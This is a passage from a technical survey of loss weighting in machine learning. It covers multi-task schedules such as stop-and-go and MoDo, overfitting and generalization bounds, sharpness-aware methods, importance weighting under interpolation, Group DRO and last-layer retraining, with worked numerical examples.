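Lu, Goswami and colleagues (2019) faced this problem in *12-in-1* when they trained one model on 12 datasets of pictures and text to answer questions about pictures, match pictures to captions, find objects from descriptions and check statements about pictures. Trained on one dataset at a time, the model converged after 5,000 steps on the smallest and 84,000 on one of the large ones. Joint training took 40,000 rounds, each with one batch per dataset, so the smallest dataset would have had eight times as many steps as it needed.

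They used a rule called dynamic stop-and-go:

1. Check each task's validation performance once per pass through its data.
2. If it has improved by less than 0.1% over two passes, put the task in stop mode, in which it trains only once every few rounds. In the main experiments this was every fourth round.
3. If performance then drops 0.5% below the task's best result, return the task to full training.

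Sampling a task less often is equivalent on average to lowering its loss weight, so stop mode amounts to cutting the weight to a quarter. The smaller datasets entered stop mode early, went back to full training when the shared network had drifted too far, and after a few cycles stayed in stop mode. The average score was 69.08 with stop-and-go and 68.52 without it. Lengthening the gaps between updates for stopped tasks improved results up to a point, then made them worse. This would be expected if too many updates cause overfitting and too few cause forgetting.

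The gain of about half a point is no larger than what Lu and colleagues got from adding an input marker that identifies the dataset. Joint training already reduced overfitting without any schedule, as the joint model did not overfit on two tasks where a separate model quickly did.

*MAGPIE* (Horych, Wessel and colleagues, 2024) tests two remedies for forgetting in a language model trained on 59 tasks related to bias in the news. The first freezes a task's own output layers when training on that task stops, but keeps sending the task's gradients to the shared encoder. This counters forgetting by keeping the encoder compatible with the frozen layers, but the encoder can still memorize the task's examples. The second, called resurrection, resumes training on a task when its validation loss starts to rise again. In a test on 20 randomly chosen tasks, each method lowered the average loss by about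 5% and reduced the loss's variation between training setups by 85%. Horych and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary and note that the choice of tasks may have affected it.

A model can also lose skills that are missing from the training mix, which have a weight of zero. After AdNanny was trained only on advertising tasks, its score on ToxiGen, a test of recognizing hateful text, fell from 0.862 to 0.396, and its average over 18 public tests fell from 0.867 to 0.819. Adding a small amount of general training data brought the average back to 0.867 and the ToxiGen score to 0.871.

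### Overfitting the held-out data

A method that uses validation results to set weights is also fitting those weights to the validation set. More of the apparent improvement is luck when the method makes more decisions or the validation set is smaller. For example, if 20 equally good models each have a validation score with a standard error of one point, the highest of the 20 scores will be, on average, almost two points above that model's true level.

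Validation results are often noisiest for the objective that most needs monitoring. Harutyunyan and colleagues set aside 15% of their training patients for validation, which gives about 2,700 stays and 350 deaths for predicting death in hospital. The hourly predictions have hundreds of thousands of validation examples, though these also come from a limited number of patients. A method that recomputes weights every few epochs may respond to chance changes in results on the small set. Averaging over several checks, or changing a weight only after a clear drop in performance, as stop-and-go does, makes this less likely.

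The usual protection is a separate test set. On Kinetics, Wang and colleagues computed the weights from the 8% they had held out and reported accuracy on other videos. Holding out data leaves less for training, which matters most for an objective with few examples. Gradient-Blending can use the held-out examples to detect that such an objective overfits, but training on those examples would have reduced the overfitting.

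Joint training adds another way for held-out data to leak, because the same picture can be in one task's test set and another task's training set. Lu and colleagues found that every test picture in one of their caption-matching datasets also appeared in the data for a question-answering task. A model trained on a question about a blue striped ball may have an unfair advantage in finding that ball in the same picture. The researchers removed all test pictures from the training and validation data of every task, which cut the training data by about 11% on average. Separate models trained on the reduced data scored 67.03 on average, compared with 67.25 before the removal.

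## How the length of training affects static and dynamic weights

Kurin and colleagues suspected that dynamic weights mainly reduce overfitting, based on another experiment with the celebrity faces. They removed dropout and weight decay from the network and trained it three times with each method to predict the 40 attributes. With equal weights, the summed training loss soon fell close to zero, while validation accuracy peaked and then declined. The decline began later with the dynamic methods.

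Weight decay had much the same effect. Adding it to the equal-weights network at strengths of 0.0001 and 0.002 produced training and validation curves that resembled those of the dynamic methods. The equal-weights network's best epoch was also about as good as theirs, although its results varied a lot between runs. An engineer who keeps the best epoch would therefore get a similar network either way. One who trains for a fixed number of epochs and keeps the last would do better with dynamic weights, even if the improvement had nothing to do with the balance between the objectives.

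If dynamic weights act as regularization, training with them should need less regularization from other sources. The table shows the weight decay that worked best for each method in the main experiments.

| Method | Faces | Street scenes | Ten robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| Random weights | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| PCGrad | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
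| GradDrop | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| MGDA | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |

No method needed more weight decay than equal weights did, and MGDA needed less on all three benchmarks. But PCGrad needed as much as equal weights on both image datasets, and the search was coarse, with only three values tried on the faces. After tuning, MGDA had a test accuracy of 90.2% on the faces, while the other methods had between 90.9% and 91.0%. MGDA may regularize too strongly for that problem.

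### Halting while the total loss can still fall

Kurin and colleagues' explanation is that some dynamic methods can stop at points where the summed loss could still fall. MGDA stops when two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. PCGrad also stops there, because removing the conflicting part of each gradient leaves nothing.

IMTL is designed to find an update at the same angle to every gradient, but its update can be zero even when the gradients agree. For example, if the gradients are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), a small step against their sum lowers all three losses. With only two parameters, however, no direction makes the same angle with all three, so IMTL's update is zero. Its weights are 3.5, −10 and 7.5, which add up to 1 and cancel the gradients exactly. This is less likely in a large network, because with millions of parameters there is usually a direction at the same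 angle to a few dozen gradients.

A network that halts in this way fits its training data less closely, which can limit overfitting as early stopping does. But early stopping uses validation performance to choose when to stop, while these methods halt wherever the training gradients happen to cancel, so the network may not perform well at that point.

To see whether halting happens in practice, Kurin and colleagues measured the length of the summed gradient every 100 steps in the runs without regularization. For the first 15 epochs, the gradient was about the same length or shorter with most dynamic methods than with equal weights. Towards the end it was longer, especially with MGDA and IMTL, and those two also finished with a higher training loss. Most of the other methods brought the training loss close to its minimum, so halting explains little about them.

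Kurin and colleagues suggest that PCGrad and GradDrop regularize through randomness, because noisy updates may steer training away from sharp minima. A version of GradDrop that ignored sign conflicts did about as well on the face data, which suggests that the noise matters more than the conflicts. Kurin and colleagues call regularization only a partial explanation of their results.

### Two parts of the error

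Chen, Fernando and colleagues (*Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning*, 2023) analyzed theoretically how the number of training steps affects static and dynamic weights. They wanted to find out why dynamic weights often fail to beat static ones, and whether the cause lies in fitting the training data or in generalizing from it.

Their measure of error is neither accuracy nor loss. It is the length of the shortest mixture of the objectives' gradients, the same mixture that MGDA computes. If this length is zero, no small step can lower every loss at once. Computed over all possible data, it gives the error on new data, which they split into two parts:

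error on new data = optimization error + generalization error

The optimization error is the length of the shortest mixture on the training data. The generalization error is the length on new data minus the length on the training data. For example, if the length is 0.02 on the training data and 0.12 on new data, the optimization error is 0.02 and the generalization error is 0.10.

This measure suits proofs about neural networks, because theory can rarely guarantee more for them than reaching a point where the gradients cancel. But it does not measure balance. A street-scene network that minimizes the class loss and ignores depth has an error of zero, because the class gradient is zero at that point and the mixture can put all its weight there.

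### Stability and the number of steps

Chen and colleagues bound the generalization error using algorithmic stability, which is how little the trained model changes when one training example is swapped for another. If no single example changes the model much, the model cannot have memorized many details of individual ones, so it should perform similarly on training data and new data.

Suppose two training runs use the same random choices on datasets of n examples that differ in just one. Until a run picks that example, the two models are identical. If each step draws two examples, the chance of having picked it after T steps is at most 2T/n. With a million examples and 10,000 steps, that is 2%. In the worst case, a run that has picked it could end up with very different gradients, so the expected squared difference grows in proportion to T/n. Taking the square root gives a bound on the generalization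 error of order

√(T/n)

The argument holds whether the loss weights are static or dynamic, so both have the same generalization bound for losses of general shape, including those of neural networks. Chen and colleagues also constructed problems in which the stability is as poor as the bound allows.

The optimization error falls as training continues. With static weights and a suitable learning rate, its bound is of order T^(−1/4). The next table adds the two parts for a million examples, leaving out constant factors.

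| Steps T | Optimization part, T^(−1/4) | Generalization part, √(T/n) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The two parts are equal when T is n^(2/3), here 10,000 steps, and each is then n^(−1/6), or 0.10. With this choice of T, the bound scales as n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much data. The 0.10 is not a prediction of any network's error, because the constants could be large or small.

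The bound is also very pessimistic for long training. Ten thousand steps of two examples each cover only 2% of a million examples, but real networks usually pass through their data many times. Xin and colleagues' translation models saw the Romanian sentences about 200 times. The theory gives a reason why more steps can hurt, but it doesn't help decide when to stop training.

### The price of avoiding conflict

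Chen and colleagues built an algorithm called MoDo, short for "multi-objective gradient with double sampling", which covers the whole range from static weights to MGDA. At each step it works like this:

1. Draw two training examples independently and compute every objective's gradient on each.
2. Use the inner products between the two sets of gradients to nudge the loss weights towards those that would give the shortest mixture. A setting γ, the weight step size, controls how far they move.
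3. Adjust the weights so that none is negative and they add up to 1.
4. Update the network with the weighted gradient.

Using two independent examples avoids a bias. Suppose an objective's gradient is +1 on half the examples and −1 on the other half, so the true average is 0. Multiplying one example's gradient by itself always gives 1, but multiplying the gradients from two independent examples gives 0 on average, which is correct.

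In the running example, with gradients (10, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8) and starting weights of 0.5 each, one step with γ = 0.001 changes the weights to about 0.475 and 0.525. With γ = 0.01, they become about 0.25 and 0.75. MGDA would set them directly to 0.062 and 0.938. With γ = 0, the weights never change, so the method is ordinary training with static weights.

A larger γ keeps the update closer to MGDA's conflict-avoiding direction, but it adds a term of order √γ to the bound on the optimization error. If γ shrinks as T^(−1/2), this term is small enough that the best error bound is n^(−1/6), the same as for static weights. But the weights then move too slowly for the theory to guarantee that the update approaches MGDA's direction.

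Guaranteeing that requires weights that change faster, so Chen and colleagues choose a γ that shrinks only as T^(−1/4). The optimization part is then of order T^(−1/8), and the best number of steps becomes n^(4/5). The error bound worsens to n^(−1/10). For a million examples, that is 0.25 after about 63,000 steps, instead of 0.10 after 10,000 steps. Halving this bound takes 1,024 times as much data.

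The extra error comes from the optimization part, and the longer training needed to reduce it raises the generalization part. A worse upper bound doesn't prove that the method is worse, because a better proof or algorithm might remove the gap.

*Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (Huang and Chen, 2026) uses MGDA's weights unless the gradients are nearly degenerate, which for two objectives means nearly identical. It then switches to fixed weights, because noise can make MGDA's weights swing widely. The switch changes the update little, since any mixture of two nearly identical gradients gives about the same result.

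They proved that the square of the optimization error shrinks as 1/T, up to logarithmic factors, compared with T^(−1/4) for an earlier stochastic version of MGDA. For two objectives, they also proved that the update approaches MGDA's direction. The method needs batches that grow during training, so 1,000 steps use about 500,000 examples. Per example, the new rate is about the same as MoDo's rate without the guarantee of avoiding conflict. *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap* (2026) includes a related proof, written with help from ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, for methods that average past gradients and keep the batch size fixed. These rates apply only to optimization error.

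### Where moving weights do hurt generalization

Chen and colleagues found a case in which the generalization bound depends on how fast the loss weights change. It requires every loss to be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. Linear regression with weight decay meets this condition, but neural networks do not.

With static weights, each step on such a loss pulls two nearby models closer together. The effect of swapping one training example therefore fades, and the generalization error stays of order n^(−1/2) however long training lasts. For a million examples, n^(−1/2) is 0.001.

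With dynamic weights, the swapped example can also change the weights. The two runs then move toward different minima, so the steps no longer reliably pull them together. Chen and colleagues proved the n^(−1/2) bound for dynamic weights only when γ is at most of order 1/T, which limits how far the weights can move over the whole run. Weights that change this slowly are not guaranteed to avoid conflict. In this setting, faster weights can have that guarantee, but only the general √(T/n) bound applies to them, and the best guarantee for the total error is n^(−1/6), or 0.10.

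### How the theory fared in experiments

Chen and colleagues first tested a small strongly convex problem. As the theory predicts, longer training lowered the total error and hardly changed the generalization error. Raising γ brought the updates closer to MGDA's direction but increased both parts of the error.

Another experiment used a two-parameter problem with a curved valley and three starting points. MGDA reached the Pareto front of the training losses from every start, but one of its solutions did badly on new data. Training with static weights got stuck in the valley from two of the starts. MoDo with γ = 0.0001 crossed the valley quickly and stopped near the best point for the average loss, while γ = 0.01 gave results like MGDA's. Training with static weights may have got stuck more because of the optimizer than because of the weights, since Elich and colleagues found that a larger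 learning rate was enough to escape a similar valley.

The most direct test of training length used a small neural network trained on handwritten digits, with results averaged over ten seeds. The three objectives were different losses for the same labels: cross-entropy, squared error and Huber loss, which is less sensitive to large errors. More steps reduced the optimization error but increased the generalization error, as predicted. A larger γ increased the optimization error.

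The same experiment shows why the theory's measure is hard to translate into performance. MGDA had the lowest error on new data by that measure, 0.0013 compared with 0.0021 for equal static weights. But its cross-entropy was higher, at 0.364 compared with 0.307. MGDA favoured the Huber loss, which has the smallest values, and if one loss has a short gradient, the shortest mixture of the gradients is also short. Generalization errors were all 0.0002 or less, too small and variable to distinguish the methods.

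For larger image problems, Chen and colleagues chose the settings by validation performance. The table shows the average change in performance compared with separate networks. In the two Office collections, each objective is to classify pictures of everyday objects from a different source or in a different style.

| Dataset | Static weights | MGDA | MoDo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31, three sources | −2.56% | −3.65% | −2.26% |
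| Office-Home, four styles | −2.85% | −5.29% | −2.24% |
| Indoor scenes, three tasks | −3.98% | −6.25% | −3.21% |

MoDo did best in every row, but it beat static weights by less than one percentage point. It also had an extra setting to tune, γ, and static weights are the case γ = 0, so a validation search should give MoDo a small advantage. MGDA did worst throughout. This agrees with the theory's claim that strict conflict avoidance hurts performance, although these experiments did not vary the length of training and cannot show whether MGDA fit the training data less well or generalized worse. On indoor scenes, MGDA seems to have done worst because it balanced the tasks poorly. It strongly favoured surface orientation and did worse than static weights on pixel labels and depth.

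### Looking for flatter solutions

If the main problem is overfitting, it may be better to treat it directly than through the weights. Phan, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Losses Reweighting*, do this by looking for flat regions, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. They adapted sharpness-aware minimization, an existing method for single tasks. For each task, a training step goes as follows:

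1. Compute the task's gradient.
2. Move the parameters a short, fixed distance uphill along it.
3. Compute the gradient again at the new point and subtract the original one. The difference shows how quickly the slope is changing.

For example, suppose two losses both have a slope of 1, but one has a curvature of 1 and the other a curvature of 100. After a move of 0.05 uphill, the slopes increase by 0.05 and 5, to 1.05 and 6. The sharper loss therefore gets a much stronger push towards flatter regions.

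An existing method such as MGDA or CAGrad then combines the original gradients across tasks and, separately, the differences. The network's shared parameters move in the direction opposite to the sum of the two results. Each task needs two gradients per step instead of one, which roughly doubles the gradient computation.

On the celebrity faces, searching for flat regions during training lowered the average error of every method tested. CAGrad's error fell from 8.52% to 8.22%, PCGrad's from 8.69% to 8.23% and IMTL's from 8.88% to 8.24%. The gap between the best and worst of these three shrank from 0.36 points to 0.02, so the choice between them mattered much less.

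The results on indoor scenes show how much of the gain depends on dynamic weights. All figures are changes relative to separate networks trained in the ordinary way.

| Method | Ordinary training | Flatter solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.0% | +3.2% |
| Plain sum of the losses | −5.6% | −1.7% |
| MGDA | −1.4% | +0.3% |
| PCGrad | −4.0% | −3.1% |
| CAGrad | −0.2% | +3.8% |
| IMTL | +0.8% | +4.8% |

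Seeking flat regions also helps static weights. The plain sum gained 3.9 points from it, about as much as CAGrad and IMTL and more than MGDA or PCGrad. CAGrad and IMTL still stayed well ahead of the plain sum, so seeking flat regions doesn't replace balancing, but the comparison didn't include static weights found by a search. Separate networks also improved, and joint training led them by less than two points at best.

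Early stopping might have produced some of this gain. On both scene datasets, Phan and colleagues reported the average over the last ten epochs, not the epoch with the best validation score. If a network had begun to overfit by then, any regularization would have helped.

They also measured gradient conflict between two tasks on images of overlapping digits or clothes. The share of batches with conflicting gradients rose above 50% in ordinary training but fell towards zero with the new method. Two unrelated directions conflict half the time, so a share near 50% may only mean that the gradients are mostly noise late in training. Mueller and colleagues found that less conflict does not necessarily improve results on new data.

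The theory behind the method bounds each task's loss on new data by the worst training loss within a small distance of the current parameters, plus a term that grows with the size of the parameters. The bound requires losses with an upper limit, which ordinary cross-entropy lacks. The supplementary material to *Beyond Losses Reweighting* adds the assumption that random changes to the parameters raise the test error on average. That is plausible for a well-trained network, but in Mueller and colleagues' experiments, sharpness did not distinguish the tasks that gained from those that lost.

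### When longer training helps

Further training can still help after validation loss starts to rise. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained image networks on data in which some labels were deliberately wrong. In large enough networks, the error on new images fell, rose around the time the network became able to fit nearly all its training examples, and then fell again as training continued, a pattern called double descent. In networks of intermediate size, the error fell once and then rose, so stopping early gave better results.

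Delayed generalization, often called grokking, is a more extreme case. Power, Burda and colleagues described it in *Grokking* (2022), where small networks learned arithmetic tables such as division modulo a prime number. In one example, the network got nearly every training example right within about 1,000 steps, but took close to a million steps to do as well on unseen examples. With weight decay, networks needed less data to generalize.

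Neither result contradicts Chen and colleagues' bound, which limits how large the generalization error can get but does not imply that it must grow. In both cases, though, a rule that ends training soon after the validation loss rises would miss the later improvement. However, the tables are small and free of noise, and a thousandfold increase in training time is rarely practical.

Both experiments trained on one objective at a time, so they don't show how loss weights affect a late improvement. In a joint network, the improvement could come at a different time for each objective, or for only some of them. Dynamic stop-and-go, which trains a task less often once its validation score levels off, would probably delay the improvement.

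## Why loss weights lose their effect once the training data are fitted exactly

Large networks can often fit every training example, including wrongly labelled ones, which researchers call interpolation. Loss weights control how much error to accept in one place in exchange for less in another, so they have little effect once the network fits every example. Researchers have studied this mostly for weights on examples or groups of examples within a single task, such as a higher weight on rare night-time photographs.

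### Errors that compete and errors that don't

Suppose a small depth network cannot distinguish two training photographs, but the car is 10 metres away in one and 12 metres away in the other. The network must predict the same distance for both. With squared error and equal weights, the best prediction is 11 metres. Tripling the weight of the first photograph moves it to 10.5. A larger network that can distinguish the photographs will predict 10 and 12. Both losses are then zero whatever their weights, so changing the weights no longer changes the predictions.

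The same reasoning applies to groups of examples. If night photographs make up 10% of the training set but half of what the car will encounter, weights of 5 for night and 0.56 for day make the training loss match the conditions of use. With these weights, a small network that cannot fit every example will make fewer mistakes at night and more by day. If a network makes no mistakes on the training set, the weights cannot shift mistakes from night to day, though the network may still make many on new night photographs.

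### Why a weight of 10 is worth a margin of 2.3

Cross-entropy needs a closer look, because it gets close to zero without reaching it. For a yes-or-no question, let the margin m be the network's score in favour of the correct answer, so that m is positive when the network is right. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is almost exactly e^(−m) when m is large. Multiplying it by 10 gives

10 × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln 10)), where ln 10 is about 2.3

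An example with weight 10 needs a margin 2.3 larger than an ordinary example to contribute the same loss. That difference is large when typical margins are about 2, but it is less than 5% of the margin when they are about 50.

In a simple linear classifier, a loss weight shifts the decision boundary less as the slope θ grows. The classifier has score θx + b and is trained on one positive example at x = 1 and one negative example at x = −1, so the margins are θ + b and θ − b. With a weight of 10 on the positive example, the total loss for a given θ is lowest when the margins differ by 2.3, which means b = 1.15. The decision boundary is then at −1.15/θ. At θ = 2 it lies at −0.58, well towards the negative example. At θ = 50 it lies at −0.02, almost at the midpoint, where equal weights would put it.

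Training keeps pushing θ up, because a larger θ lowers both losses. But the gradient shrinks along with the losses, so under plain gradient descent θ grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Moving the boundary from −0.10 to −0.05 takes 100,000 times as many steps as it took to reach −0.10. The weight's effect disappears in the limit, but some of it can remain after any practical training run.

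### Cats and dogs at weights from 256:1 to 1:256

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether loss weights lose their effect in real networks. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 small photographs of each. They used 17 ratios of cat weight to dog weight, from 256:1 to 1:256, with nine random seeds for each ratio, and trained for 1,000 epochs. During training, they tracked the share of test images each network labelled as dogs.

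Early in training, that share depended heavily on the weights. By the end, for most ratios, it was indistinguishable from the share with equal weights. The networks also agreed about individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% agreement among networks that differed only in their random seed. (The first figure has an advantage, because each of the 17 models was a majority vote over nine seeds.)

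When Byrd and Lipton trained a language model to recognize paraphrases, the effect of extreme weights faded slowly, taking more than 100 epochs to settle. Engineers usually fine-tune such a model for only three or four epochs, so weights can still matter in ordinary practice, at least where training is short.

Cats and dogs are distinct enough that a perfect classifier would be the same whatever the weights. To rule this out as the reason the weights had little effect, the researchers flipped 5% of the training labels, so that no general rule could match every label. The network memorized the wrong labels, and the weights still had little effect. Leaving out part of one class did change the predictions, and raising the weight of the smaller class to make up for the missing images did not restore the balance.

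Some kinds of regularization preserved part of the effect. An L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the parameters to the loss, did so probably because it stops the margins from growing without limit. Dropout, which does not limit the margins, made no difference. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, also preserved some of the effect, but the researchers could not explain why. They point out that the effect of a loss weight therefore depends on the strength of an apparently unrelated penalty. A later replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found that an L2 penalty restored some of the effect when the classes were equally large but not when they were unequal.

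### Why training ends up in the same place

A theorem about linear classifiers inspired the cats-and-dogs experiment. When a straight boundary can divide the data without errors, many other boundaries can too. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that, on such data, gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples, called the maximum-margin classifier.

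The boundary farthest from the training points depends on where the examples are, not on their weights. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain that giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and adding copies of a point does not change which boundary is farthest from the points. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out the theory for weighted losses, including cases in which the model learns the weights as it trains.

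Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the result to almost any dynamic weights. (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, means training on the plain average loss.) Their argument is clearest for a linear model with squared error. Suppose there are three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training examples:

- input (1, 0, 1) with label 4
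- input (0, 1, 1) with label 5

Infinitely many parameter settings fit both labels, such as (4, 5, 0) and (1, 2, 3). But each gradient step adds some multiple of the first input and some multiple of the second, so training can only reach settings of the form (a, c, a + c). The only one of these that fits both labels is (1, 2, 3). The weights change the multiples, and therefore the path training takes, but it still ends at (1, 2, 3). This holds for both static and dynamic weights, provided the training error reaches zero.

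Zhai and colleagues tested this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Equal weights, static weights that balanced the two digits and dynamic weights all led to the same parameters. They also proved a version of this result for very wide neural networks, assuming that the dynamic weights converge to positive values. If a network trained with a small L2 penalty still fits its training data almost perfectly, its predictions stay close to those of an unweighted network. In the six-image test, the three weightings still gave the same result with a penalty of 0.1. They gave different results with a penalty of 10, but the training error was then no longer zero.

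These theorems cover linear models and networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models, trained to convergence. Ordinary networks learn new features during training, so the solution they reach could depend more on the path of training than the theory implies.

### What weights do before the data are fitted

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, followed a small network through training on four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. With equal weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it made all three distinctions by about step 70.

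A simplified model in which the time needed to learn each distinction can be calculated illustrates why. If the common classes are R times as large as the rare ones, the last distinction takes √R times as long to learn as the first, or 3.2 times as long for R = 10. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size reduce this ratio to about 1.13, and it never exceeds 1.41 however unequal the classes are. The weighted and unweighted models end up with the same outputs. The weights affect only the order in which the model learns the distinctions, so they help if training stops before the unweighted model catches up.

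### Group DRO

Dynamic weights run into the same limit, and the best-known example is group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, designed a version of it for large networks. The aim is to minimize the loss of whichever group is doing worst, which makes it a relative of Chebyshev scalarization with groups in place of objectives. Each group has a weight q, and training repeats two operations:

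1. Multiply a group's weight by exp(η × its current loss), where η is a small constant, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
2. Take a gradient step on the loss multiplied by the group's weight.

With η = 0.01 and steady losses of 1.2 and 0.2, the ratio between the two weights grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 100 updates of both. When both losses are close to zero, each update multiplies the weights by factors close to 1, so the weights barely change.

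The researchers tested it on three datasets where a misleading clue usually gives the right answer. In the first, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear in front of water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the second, the task is to identify the hair colour of celebrities, and only 1,387 of 162,770 images show blond men. In the third, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" misleadingly suggest that it does. The table gives accuracy on new examples from the group with the lowest accuracy.

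| Training | Birds | Hair colour | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average loss, fitted fully | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, fitted fully | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Plain average loss, strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Group DRO, strong L2 penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Plain average loss, early stopping | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

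When the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, Group DRO helped on the bird dataset but hardly at all on the other two. Every group's training loss was already near zero, so there was no worst group to give more weight to, even though accuracy on new examples differed greatly between groups.

Regularization alone lowered accuracy on the worst group. The L2 penalties were 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength, enough to stop the network from fitting all the training data. On the bird images, the network trained on the average loss then fit the rare groups poorly, classifying only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly. Group DRO classified 97.5% of them correctly, and most of that accuracy carried over to new images. On the sentences, a stronger L2 penalty didn't help, but early stopping did.

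Even then, small groups overfitted more. On the birds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a setting. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land. The added term raised worst-group accuracy on the birds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

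They also compared Group DRO with static balancing, which sampled every group equally often. They tuned the regularization and the stopping point of each method, which gave these worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Birds | Hair colour | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average loss | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

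Static balancing achieved over 85% of Group DRO's gain on the two image datasets but none of it on the sentence dataset, where the network concentrated too much on the rarest group. Equal sampling is only one choice of static weights, though, and the researchers did not search for better ones. They do show that such a search could fail. In their example with two curved losses, no fixed weights lead to the model with the lowest worst-case loss, much as no weights selected model C earlier.

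### Losses that fade more slowly

A more direct fix is to change the loss. The factor of 10 turned into a fixed shift of 2.3 because cross-entropy falls exponentially as the margin grows. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the maximum-margin result holds for a large family of losses that fall faster than any power of the margin, but not for losses that fall more slowly.

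If the example on the line uses the loss 1/m and the positive example has a weight of 10, the total loss is 10/(θ + b) + 1/(θ − b). For a fixed θ, this is lowest when the positive margin is √10, or about 3.2, times the negative one. The weight sets a ratio between the margins instead of a difference, so its effect doesn't fade as they grow.

Multiplying the margins inside the loss has a similar effect. If the loss for the positive example is e^(−m/2) instead of e^(−m), that example needs about twice the margin of the negative one, however large both become. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) proposes a loss of this kind, which multiplies the scores and also adds constants to them. An added constant by itself acts like a loss weight, and its effect fades in the same way. The table shows where the boundary lies under each method, with 0 being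 its position under equal weights and an ordinary loss.

| Method | θ = 2 | θ = 10 | θ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential loss, weight of 10 | −0.58 | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| Loss of 1/m, weight of 10 | −0.52 | −0.52 | −0.52 |
| Exponential loss, positive margin halved | −0.10 | −0.29 | −0.32 |

Wang and colleagues tested the slower-fading loss on images of cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs, and on 2% of the celebrity faces, with very unequal groups. All the networks reached 100% training accuracy. The test sets were balanced, and each figure is an average over ten runs. The stronger weights are the ordinary weights raised to the power 1.5 for the animals and 2 for the faces.

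| Dataset and loss | No weights | Ordinary weights | Stronger weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, cross-entropy | 60.5% | 57.8% | 57.4% |
| Cats and dogs, slower-fading loss | 56.4% | 60.4% | 63.0% |
| Faces, cross-entropy | 79.6% | 79.3% | 78.7% |
| Faces, slower-fading loss | 78.5% | 80.7% | 82.7% |

Without early stopping, weights helped only with the slower-fading loss. Early stopping helped cross-entropy with ordinary weights just as much, bringing it to 62.5% on the animal images and 84.9% on the face images. Engineers who already use early stopping therefore have little to gain from a new loss.

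The new losses also need tuning. The loss that multiplies and adds to the scores reached 58.6% on the animals with settings from around the originally recommended range, and 69.3% after a wider search. On the faces, none of the new losses did as well for the worst group as the simplest remedy, discarding images until all groups were the same size. That gave 72.1%, though with a standard error of 8.6 points, compared with 53.3% for the slower-fading loss and 66.5% when Group DRO was added to it.

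### Retraining only the last layer

An engineer can also make loss weights effective again without changing the loss. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) popularized a method that trains a network as usual, freezes everything except the final layer, and retrains that layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The final layer has few parameters, so it often can't fit all the held-out examples. Reducing the error on some examples then increases it on others, and the weights affect the balance between them.

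Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculated how large those weights should be. The usual rule sets the weight of the rare class to the ratio of the class sizes, which is 4 if the rare class makes up 20% of the data. For squared error and normally distributed features, they found that equal accuracy on both classes requires

ρ = r + (r − 1) × δ/(2p − δ)

where r is that ratio, p is the rare class's share and δ is the number of parameters per example. With a thousand examples per parameter, ρ is almost exactly 4. With five examples per parameter, δ is 0.2 and ρ is 7. Once δ reaches 0.4, no weight is large enough. So the weight has to grow as the model comes closer to fitting everything, and eventually no weight works. In tests on two image datasets, the corrected weight did better than the usual rule when only about 20 images were available for retraining.

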